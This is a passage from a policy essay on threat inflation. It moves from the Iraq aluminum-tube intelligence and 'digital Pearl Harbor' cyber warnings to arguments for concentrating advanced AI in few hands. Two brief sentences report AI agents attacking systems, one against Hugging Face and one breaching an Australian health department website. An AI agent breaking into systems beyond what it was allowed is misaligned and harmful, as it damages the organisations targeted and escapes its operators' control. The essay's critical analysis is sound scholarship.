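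By May the department had found a better explanation, that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Iraq had used similar tubes as the bodies of 81-millimeter rockets since the 1980s, and it still had 66,737 of them in 1996. The CIA replied that the new tubes matched a centrifuge the engineer Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s. The table compares the dimensions, using figures from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

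| | Tubes Iraq ordered | Zippe's rotors | Iraq's rocket tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 69–76 mm | 74.4 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | Under 1 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 279–381 mm | 900 mm |

The tubes matched the rocket in all three measurements but matched the centrifuge only in inner diameter. Every agency agreed that Iraq could have machined them into rotors. But the alloy would have performed about half as well as the materials Iraq had used before 1991, so Iraq would have needed twice as many centrifuges and a new design.

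The CIA also pointed out that Iraq was paying a high price, demanding very exact dimensions and shipping the tubes through other countries to hide where they were going. But UN resolutions banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it had a reason to hide even a purchase for rockets. The Army's experts on conventional weapons supported the CIA, saying the tubes' walls were about twice as thick as those of known small rockets, but they had overlooked Iraq's own rocket, whose walls were as thick as the tubes'.

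Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine more reports on the tubes without adding a new technical argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. In September 2002 the CIA gave its data to outside contractors, who endorsed the centrifuge theory one day later without discussing the data with any other agency.

### From the estimate to the speeches

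On September 8, 2002, Condoleezza Rice said on television that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs." The Energy Department had been disputing this for seventeen months. A few days later, an unnamed official told *The New York Times* that the best nuclear scientists at laboratories such as Oak Ridge agreed with the CIA. Energy officials, including the head of intelligence at Oak Ridge, later told the Senate committee that the vast majority did not agree.

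That month members of the committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the same kind of joint report that had forecast Soviet missiles. The agencies had only a few weeks to write it, so the drafters took most of the section on the tubes from a CIA paper. The estimate said that "most agencies" considered the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts were in the minority. The majority included the agencies that intercept communications and study satellite images, neither of which specialized in centrifuges.

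The State Department's intelligence bureau also thought the tubes were for rockets, and it was the only agency to reject the conclusion that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. The Energy Department accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and a report that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The report about uranium from Niger turned out to be based on forged documents.

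The government published a version of the estimate in early October, shortly before Congress voted on the war. Kaufmann counts forty caveats and dissents that the government kept secret. It disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that its own centrifuge experts were among them. Members of Congress could read the full classified text, but few did. The House and Senate authorized force by large majorities, and many members gave the nuclear threat as a main reason for their vote.

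Bush repeated the claim about the tubes in his State of the Union address in January 2003. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented it to the UN Security Council in February, though he admitted that experts disagreed. By then inspectors had returned to Iraq. On March 7 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that its inspectors had visited 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. His analysts thought it "highly unlikely" that Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said that disarming Iraq would take months, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

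### What investigators found

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. It found no design for a centrifuge that could use the tubes. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry that Bush ordered, summarizes the group's explanation that Iraq's rockets were inaccurate and engineers demanded more exact tubes, hoping to improve accuracy. The engineers had little time to find the real cause of the inaccuracy, and some feared that their superiors would blame them for faulty parts. Old tubes had also corroded in storage, which would explain why Iraq wanted a protective coating.

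Some facts did not fit this account. Iraq had previously built rockets from less exact tubes, and just before the war it accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to import better ones. The group attributed this to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. It also found that Saddam was still interested in nuclear weapons and might have resumed work on them if the UN had lifted the sanctions. Containment had worked for twelve years, but it might have failed if other governments had stopped supporting it.

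According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee concluded that the intelligence available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets. The error was therefore avoidable at the time.

The WMD Commission criticized how analysts had reasoned. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear program before the Gulf War, and the agencies did not want to be surprised again. They began by assuming that Iraq was probably hiding weapons, which the commission considered reasonable, but gradually stopped treating this assumption as something evidence could disprove. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". During the missile gap, SAC's officers had similarly explained the lack of visible missiles by saying that the Soviet Union had hidden them in barns.

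### Why open debate did not expose the claim

Many scholars expect democracies to be good at rejecting weak arguments for war. Citizens fund wars through their taxes and sometimes die in them, so they have a reason to examine the case for war. Leaders have to defend that case in public against journalists, experts and political opponents, who should expose false or self-serving claims. Scholars call this process the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann argues that it failed in 2002 and 2003, although much of the information that could have discredited the government's claims was already available.

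He thinks the Bush administration succeeded partly by changing the question. Suppose that when the question is how to protect Iraq's neighbors, 60 of 100 voters prefer containing Iraq and 40 prefer invading it. The government then persuades voters that the question is how to prevent an attack on American cities. If 25 of the 60 would support a war for that purpose, 65 voters now favor invasion, although nobody has changed their mind about protecting Iraq's neighbors. Changing the question split the Democrats, the opposition party, and those who still preferred containment could not win over the rest of their party.

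The president also controlled the secret evidence. Officials quoted a senior Iraqi defector, Hussein Kamel, to show that Iraq had lied to inspectors, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons. Critics inside the government could answer only by leaking information, which put their careers at risk, and the leaks often came too late.

The public tended to trust the White House over its critics, even when the critics had good evidence. In December 2002, Americans said by 52% to 36% that they would believe the administration over international inspectors. Vice President Dick Cheney took advantage of this trust in March 2003, when he said that ElBaradei was wrong and that his agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. According to Kaufmann, the agency had a better record than its more alarmed critics.

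The press relied heavily on officials. Kaufmann cites a study of two weeks of evening news on four television networks in early 2003, which found that more than half of the 393 people quoted on Iraq were American officials and 4% were Americans who expressed doubts about the policy. He adds that reporters had few prominent opponents to quote because so many Democrats supported the war or kept quiet.

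The last condition was the fear that followed the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials encouraged people to connect Saddam with the attacks, often by mentioning both in the same passage. In polls before the war, between 45% and 66% of Americans said he had helped the attackers. Bush acknowledged in September 2003 that there was no evidence of this.

### Was September 11 enough?

The political scientist Ronald Krebs thinks Kaufmann gave too much weight to American institutions and too little to September 11. The two debated the question in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). In passages quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), Krebs argues that frightened people think more about what could happen than about how likely it is. An opponent who said Saddam probably had no nuclear weapons could not rule out that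 he did. Many Democrats kept quiet, even if they did not believe Bush, because they had no answer the public would accept. Krebs calls this rhetorical coercion.

Daniel Nexon, who wrote the post, largely agrees but worries that the argument is circular. The opposition's failure does not show that it had to fail, since better organization or a different appeal might have worked. He adds that some Democrats may have shared the public's fear, not just yielded to it.

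Kaufmann defended his explanation in the exchange, and his original article has evidence for it. Support for invading Iraq reached 74% in November 2001, then fell to about 50% by August 2002. It began to rise only when the administration started its campaign, and reached 66% in March 2003. Fear of terrorism alone does not explain why support recovered. But about half the public favored an invasion before the campaign began, which suggests Krebs is right about how receptive people were. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both presidential power and public fear as explanations for the failure of debate.

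### Honest error and exaggeration

Kaufmann also argues that the intelligence agencies were not to blame and that officials chose the intelligence that suited their policy. The case of the tubes does not fit this account well. He lists the CIA among the agencies that had doubted the nuclear explanation, but the Senate report, published around the same time as his article, shows that the CIA was the main advocate of that explanation. The agency adopted it in April 2001, five months before the September 11 attacks and more than a year before the public campaign for war.

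Robert Jervis, whose work on the security dilemma shaped the study of offense and defense, thought the intelligence failure was largely an honest mistake. Shepherd Express quotes his view that people's "expectations and needs" strongly influenced what they saw in the evidence. He thought it was reasonable to infer from Iraq's history that Saddam was hiding weapons, and that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably wouldn't have led them to the right conclusion. The WMD Commission similarly found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments. Kaufmann reports that several analysts, most of them unnamed, complained to journalists about such pressure.

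Honest error cannot explain what officials told the public. The CIA had told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, so Rice's statement went well beyond the evidence. This was threat inflation, even if she believed that Iraq had a nuclear program. The Senate's 2004 report did not settle whether officials had exaggerated, because the committee had postponed its review of their public statements.

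Jervis also denies that the intelligence failure caused the war. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he says the administration had already decided on its policy and would not have let new information change it. Kaufmann agrees that senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001. But he thinks they probably could not have won political support for an invasion if the public and Congress had known how weak the evidence was.

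### Accepting the threat but not the war

In Britain, Prime Minister Tony Blair had to persuade a more skeptical public. Roe's *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* examines his case and distinguishes between an audience accepting that an issue is a matter of security and accepting that it justifies a particular extraordinary measure. Many people in Britain agreed that Saddam was dangerous but wanted to give the inspectors more time, or opposed a war without UN approval. In February 2003, perhaps a million people marched against the war in London.

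Parliament was similarly divided. On March 18, an amendment stating that the case for war had not yet been established won 217 votes, including 139 from Blair's Labour Party, but failed. The House of Commons then approved military action by 412 votes to 149.

Other governments also accepted much of the claim that Iraq was a threat but rejected the war. In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance to disarm, but Britain and the United States later failed to win enough support for a resolution authorizing force. Germany refused to take part in the invasion. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024) traces the difference between Britain and Germany to the personal choices of Blair and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder.

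Even in the United States, more people believed in the threat than supported the war on Bush's terms. In polls from late 2002, 70% to 90% of Americans expected Saddam to eventually attack their country with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In March 2003, only 55% supported an invasion without UN approval or allies. Bush no longer needed to persuade the rest, because Congress had authorized him to use force five months earlier.

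## Warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s

Warnings of a catastrophic computer attack rarely come with a date, so they are harder to test than the claim about Iraqi weapons, which investigators could check soon after the invasion. In June 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told a congressional committee that America's poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen, a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. Officials have repeated the comparison ever since. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying that an attack of unprecedented scale is "assured", perhaps in one year and perhaps in five.

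### What the warnings were for

The table lists some prominent American warnings and the measures they supported. The 1991 and 2003 quotations come from *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009).

| Year | Warning | Measures it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | A National Research Council panel: terrorists may soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb" | Common security standards and more research |
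| 1996 | Jamie Gorelick, deputy attorney general: expect a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor | A presidential commission, then an FBI warning center and industry groups for sharing information |
| 2003 | The White House: no large attack has happened, but this is no time to "be too sanguine" | A national strategy that relied mainly on voluntary action by companies |
| 2007 | Mike McConnell, director of national intelligence: an attack on one big bank could cost the economy more than September 11 | A largely secret program, costing billions of dollars, to monitor and protect government networks |
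| 2010 | Senator Susan Collins: the country cannot wait for a "cyber 9/11" | A bill giving the president emergency powers over private networks, which never became law |

Leon Panetta, then the defense secretary, gave the best-known warning in October 2012, in a speech to business executives in New York. He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He called the result a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He also cited a virus that had wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, that August. The attack was expensive, but it did not stop the company from pumping oil.

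Panetta wanted Congress to pass a bill setting security standards for companies that run essential services. Business groups opposed it, and the Senate blocked it in August 2012 and again in November, a month after his speech. President Barack Obama then ordered officials to write voluntary standards. Panetta also said the armed forces needed the option of acting first against an imminent attack. In October, Obama signed a secret directive on offensive and defensive cyber operations. The press reported its existence in November, and Edward Snowden leaked the text in 2013. The Pentagon planned to expand its Cyber Command from about 900 people to 4,900, and its next budget request included $4.7 billion for cyber operations, about $800 million more than before.

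The Senate rejected the rules for companies, but the directive needed no vote in Congress, and the public could not read its terms for months. The warning therefore did not lead to ordinary safety regulation, while the secret military powers, which are much closer to extraordinary measures, went ahead.

### Disasters, everyday life and experts

In 1998 the Copenhagen School mentioned cyber security only as an attempted securitization with "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum thought later events had made this judgment out of date. In 2007, for example, attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and news websites with traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. The press called the attack the first war in cyberspace, and in 2008 NATO backed a new cyber defense center in Estonia. Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that a threat to a network becomes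 a political matter when a speaker connects it to something people already want to protect, such as the economy or the state. They describe three ways speakers make this connection.

Hansen and Nissenbaum use "hypersecuritization" for scenarios in which many severe harms follow from one another almost at once. Buzan had used the word for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them, but they drop exaggeration from the definition. In 1996, for example, RAND drew up an exercise that included looted banks, plane and train crashes, power failures at air bases, broken cash machines and a manipulated stock market. Planners for nuclear war could refer to Hiroshima, but no cyberattack had caused a comparable disaster, so people warning of one invoked Pearl Harbor. This left them open to the charge of exaggeration, but the size of the imagined disaster also made it seem reckless to ignore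 them.

The second way is to appeal to everyday experience. Few people can picture a collapsing financial network, but many have had a virus on their computer or a fraudulent charge on their card. In June 2007, a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 Danes without their medication. Such experiences make the larger scenario easier to believe. The appeal also makes ordinary users suspects, since a careless person's computer can be used to attack somebody else's. FBI officials suggested that computer owners be licensed, like drivers.

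Hansen and Nissenbaum call the third way technification, in which a speaker presents an issue as one that only experts can resolve, so the experts' solution appears politically neutral. But someone still has to decide who pays for security, whom the authorities may monitor and who gets access to the tools. If these look like engineering questions, people without technical training have little standing to object. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler has found a similar pattern in debates on misinformation and children's use of social media. In an abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026), she argues that calling such problems cybersecurity encourages deference to supposed specialists and makes the resulting decisions harder to see.

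Technification matters even more for AI, because the laboratory that warns about a model may be the only one able to test it. Suppose a laboratory announces that its unreleased model can break into most hospital networks. Outside experts can repeat the test only if the laboratory gives them access. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, the Energy Department had its own centrifuge experts and much of the same data as the CIA, so it could explain why the CIA was wrong. There may be no independent experts able to check claims about a withheld model in the same way. Even if the laboratory is right about the hospitals, its engineers have no special authority on who should control the model.

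It may also be unclear which experts are relevant. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR published an investigation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In his satirical newsletter *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, praised the authors' talent in AI safety but complained that nobody with cyber security experience had contributed.

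### The comparison with Iraq

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), by Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, compared the cyber warnings with the case for invading Iraq. In 2002 officials had made alarming claims that the public could not check, and newspapers had repeated claims from anonymous officials as if they were independent evidence. Brito and Watkins thought the same was happening with cyber security. Two influential works, a 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and *Cyber War* (2010), by the former White House official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, warned of grave danger. Brito and Watkins found that the incidents these works described were mostly espionage and temporary website failures, and that readers could not see the classified evidence that supposedly showed worse.

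Brito and Watkins also warned of a "cyber-industrial complex", in which contractors profit from the fears that justify their contracts. They wanted officials to stop using apocalyptic language, declassify more evidence and treat spying, crime and sabotage as separate problems.

The comparison with Iraq fits the secrecy better than the threat itself. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, whereas hackers were already stealing secrets and money on a large scale. Stuxnet, discovered the year before, also showed that software could destroy machinery. Brito and Watkins had good reason to demand better evidence, but the lack of public evidence did not show that the danger was small.

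### Lawson and the French refrigerators

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, has studied these warnings for more than a decade and calls them cyber-doom rhetoric. His *Beyond Cyber-Doom* compares the imagined disasters with military history and sociological research on real ones. People rarely panic for long, and societies usually recover from blackouts and bombing faster than planners expect, as Britain did in 1940.

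*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) applies the same criticism to AI companies. Axios had reported that companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months, and were "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson accepts that planning for emergencies is useful, but he thinks these exercises also serve as marketing, because journalists treat serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is real. RAND's 1996 exercise had imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks, but Lawson wrote that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks had so far been Iran's least effective response.

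Three days before he published this, on October 11, hackers took over refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Reuters' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026) reported at least 350 affected stores. Danfoss, which made the equipment, said many of the units ran outdated software or were too old to receive security updates, and experts found thousands of control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. The summary of Jeyaretnam's *Time* article, *Cyberattack on Supermarket Fridges in France Highlights Food Systems’ Vulnerability* (2026), told readers that cyberattacks "aren't just stealing your passwords; they're spoiling your food", which is a good example of the appeal to everyday life.

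On October 22 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that AI agents may have facilitated the attack. Lawson replied the next day. Lawson (2026), *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, identifies five tactics in this and similar claims:

- **Conflation** combines different problems into one large threat. Marcus listed the French attack alongside AI agents accessing bank accounts, a Latin American "cybercartel" and deepfakes.
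- **Strategic ambiguity** leaves the audience to fill in the missing facts. The words "may have been" suggested a link to AI without asserting one.
- **Appropriation** uses the fear caused by one kind of event to warn about another. The Associated Press reported that nobody knew whether AI was involved, then quoted a computer scientist who expected AI to cause more such attacks.
- **Turning fact into fiction** goes further and gives a real event a cause for which there is no evidence.
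- **Determinism** presents a possible future as certain.

Lawson had good reason to doubt the link. Experts had told Politico that the hackers most likely used traditional methods, and the Wikipedia page that Marcus cited did not mention AI agents. But Lawson's category of strategic ambiguity needs careful use, because honest writers also say "may have been" to report uncertainty. The phrase is misleading only when the writer has no evidence to make the possibility worth raising. There was a little evidence in this case. The computer scientist pointed out that OpenAI's systems had breached an Australian health department website the month before, so an accident at an AI laboratory was at least conceivable.

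On November 9, French authorities blamed the fridge cyberattacks on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that about 700 stores were hit and at least 15 fires resulted. Investigators cited Farsi text, hacking tools and infrastructure that the unit had used to study other industrial equipment. Martin's detailed account does not mention AI. The Center for AI Safety reports that Iranian hackers use AI to attack on a larger scale, so AI may have helped. But nobody who suggested this in October had evidence.

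The remedy depends on the cause. Supermarkets can replace old controllers and disconnect them from the internet, but restricting access to AI models would not have secured equipment that was already exposed. Experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, think familiar security controls can contain most of the risk even from attacks that do involve AI agents.

### What the attacks did

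Stuxnet came closest to the physical sabotage that the warnings described. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran. The worm also spread to more than 100,000 computers elsewhere, but did little damage to them because it was designed to sabotage only one kind of installation. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

In December 2015, Russian hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. They took control of operators' computers at three electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A more automated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Skeptics had often dismissed this kind of attack, but storms had caused longer outages in Ukraine.

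NotPetya was far more expensive. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread between computers, destroying data, and reached companies around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It recovered a vital part of its network from a copy in Ghana that survived only because a power cut had disconnected it. The White House later put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. This was a real cascade, though it did not bring down a financial system or a government.

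NotPetya also bears on who should hold dangerous capabilities, because exclusive control by a secretive and highly skilled agency failed to keep an exploit from Russia. The US National Security Agency had kept a software flaw secret for years so that it could exploit it. Somebody stole the agency's exploit and published it in April 2017, and NotPetya used the same flaw as one of its ways to spread. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organizations had not installed it.

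Many experts expected Russia to combine such attacks with its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. About an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military relied on. Other hackers wiped data from government computers. But when Russia tried to destroy Ukraine's power supply that autumn, it used mainly missiles and drones. *AI and Cyber* (2025), Tom Johansmeyer's commentary for the British defense institute RUSI, calls Russia's cyber results "disappointing" and warns that people are now securitizing AI just as prematurely.

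The absence of a digital Pearl Harbor since 1991 is strong evidence against the view that one was close, and only weak evidence against the view that one was unlikely but possible. If the chance of one had been 10% a year, the chance of seeing none in 35 years would be about 2.5%. At 2% a year, it would be about 49%. The record also cannot rule out that AI has raised the yearly risk.

### Did the warnings prevent something worse?

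Defenders of the warnings can reply that the harm was serious even without one major disaster. One supermarket owner estimated that the French attack may have cost tens of millions of euros (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation*). A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, and French blood banks had to move some of their blood to other refrigerators. Lawson's remark about Iran's ineffective cyberattacks seems less convincing after these events.

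Defenders of the warnings can also say that the disaster did not happen because governments and companies prepared for it. This general claim can't be tested, since any year without a disaster would confirm it, but some specific cases support it. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials and the security company ESET stopped malware designed to cut the power to about two million people. Ukraine had learned from earlier attacks on its grid, and foreign governments and companies had spent years helping it prepare. Just before the invasion, its parliament changed the law so that ministries could move their data to servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles.

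These cases support spending on defense, but they do not show that the most alarming warnings were needed to get it. In the United States, an attack much smaller than the one Panetta described led to compulsory cyber security rules, which his speech had not achieved. In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to break into Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Within three months, the government had imposed such rules on the operators of major pipelines.

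## Early arguments for keeping dangerous AI in few hands, 2019 to 2025

People who warned of a digital Pearl Harbor usually wanted more spending on defense. Between 2019 and 2025, several writers on advanced technology went further, arguing that some inventions may leave no workable defense, or that only the leader in AI will be able to defend itself. They drew conclusions from this about who should hold such power.

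### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball to luck.

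An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. If governments banned nuclear physics, some of the students they expelled would work out why, and some of those would talk. Confiscating glass and batteries would not work because they are everywhere. Punishment would not deter the few people who would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves.

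Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. One in a million would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them tried once to destroy a city and the police stopped 99%, the rest would destroy 80 cities, or eight if the police stopped 99.9%. States would therefore have to catch almost all of them in advance, which Bostrom thinks would take constant surveillance. In his illustration, every citizen wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts officers to suspicious behavior. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

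Domestic surveillance does not help if another state refuses to adopt it, or if states have a reason to attack. Bostrom therefore adds a form of global governance that could compel any state to cooperate on such matters. Under his argument, a single dominant superpower could provide it.

He calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it does not. He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow reform. He says his argument is one reason to want these powers but does not settle whether they would be good overall. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

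Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on defense failing. He defines a period of vulnerability as ending when people can affordably keep the attacks from doing unacceptable damage. He wants governments and researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he says this is not enough where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, as his thought experiment assumes. That assumption is reasonable for nuclear explosions, since nobody knows how to make a city blast-proof. It is less clearly reasonable for computer attacks, because people can repair software and restore data from copies. Bostrom mentions hackers only in a note, as evidence that some people do damage out of greed, ideology or curiosity, and he adds that their attacks are far less destructive than nuclear ones.

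Bostrom's point about timing has the largest political consequences. A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so governments may have to build the system before they know of any specific threat. Anyone who accepts this has agreed to an extraordinary measure without evidence of a particular danger. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

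### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 was much milder. In February 2019 it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 of computing.

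OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognize the model's writing, but it could not have kept the technology from a determined group for long. As with the cyber warnings, the lack of misuse could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay helped.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

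In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and founder of an AI investment firm, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by about 2030.

In "The Free World Must Prevail," chapter IIId of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the military effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of AI scientists could produce a similar lead within a few years. The leading country could then locate a rival's quietest submarines, sabotage the rival's missiles with mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He argues that a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months,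 would be enough to defeat even a nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner expects the leading country to have excellent missile defenses and to use superintelligence to protect its power grid and computer networks. In his account, defense fails only for countries that have fallen behind. His argument leads to concentrated control more directly than Bostrom's, because on his view a country can be safe only by getting the technology first and keeping it from its enemies.

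*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives reasons to doubt that even superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and tiny drones sent against its missiles would probably miss some. If an attacker disabled 99% of a country's 3,000 warheads, the remaining 30 could still destroy many of the attacker's cities, so the attacker would need near-perfect success on the first attempt.

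Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts, in the chapter "IV. The Project", that the leading American laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, probably through defense contracts. A few hundred researchers would work at a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The United States would share peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects, and would use force if necessary to stop others. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the danger had passed.

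Aschenbrenner gives two main reasons for putting the government in charge. He thinks no startup could stop Chinese spies from stealing a model. He also thinks no chief executive should command what amounts to a military force, while courts, elections and a chain of command have restrained governments for centuries. Both reasons concern who would be the safest holder, the last of the five premises behind concentrated control. They are stronger as arguments against private control than as arguments for a secret national project. Aschenbrenner notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and he proposes that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders.

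Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the prediction is itself an act, because describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. Aschenbrenner's own wording partly supports this criticism, since he calls the project "the only sane one" of the available options. It is harder to show that his essays changed what governments did. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission may have reached the idea independently.

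### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that China would act while the United States was still building a weapon that could dominate it. China could steal the model, disrupt its training or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

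They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The Center for AI Safety, which urges policymakers to adopt the strategy, compares it to mutual nuclear deterrence in the Cold War. The three men wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the credible threat of offense "is likely the best defense", and called for the United States to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks. Britain's Air Staff had reasoned the same way about bombers in the 1920s.

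In this plan, the attacker's strength prevents a monopoly, because neither side can take a decisive lead if neither can protect its data centers. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, the plan relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival finishes its project. Each government would have to judge from uncertain intelligence how close the other was to finishing, and would have a reason to act early. Such judgments can be badly wrong, as in the late 1950s, when American claims of a "missile gap" greatly overstated the Soviet arsenal.

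"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) takes a different approach to terrorists, whom nobody can reliably deter. It argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and against power and water systems, whose operators may take years to install software updates. It calls for governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, and for companies to guard the parameters of their most dangerous models. A few states and companies would therefore hold the technology, under threat from each other.

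### Threat and risk in American texts

Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks are prominent but may not be typical. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 texts from American government bodies, technical experts and the news outlets CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages by topic, using 30 codes. The most common codes were "security" (1,367 uses) and "risk" (1,135). "Threat" had 383 uses and "adversary" had 255. The table shows how often some of the codes occurred together.

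| | Risk | Threat | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

"Risk" was about three times as common as "threat", which explains some of the differences. Even so, "regulation" accompanied about 6% of the uses of "risk" and 2% of the uses of "threat", while "security" accompanied 13% of the uses of "risk" and 23% of the uses of "threat". This fits Olaf Corry's distinction between managing a risk and defeating a threat. The figures for "control" do not show how many writers wanted to concentrate AI in a few hands, because the word can also refer to keeping an AI system obedient.

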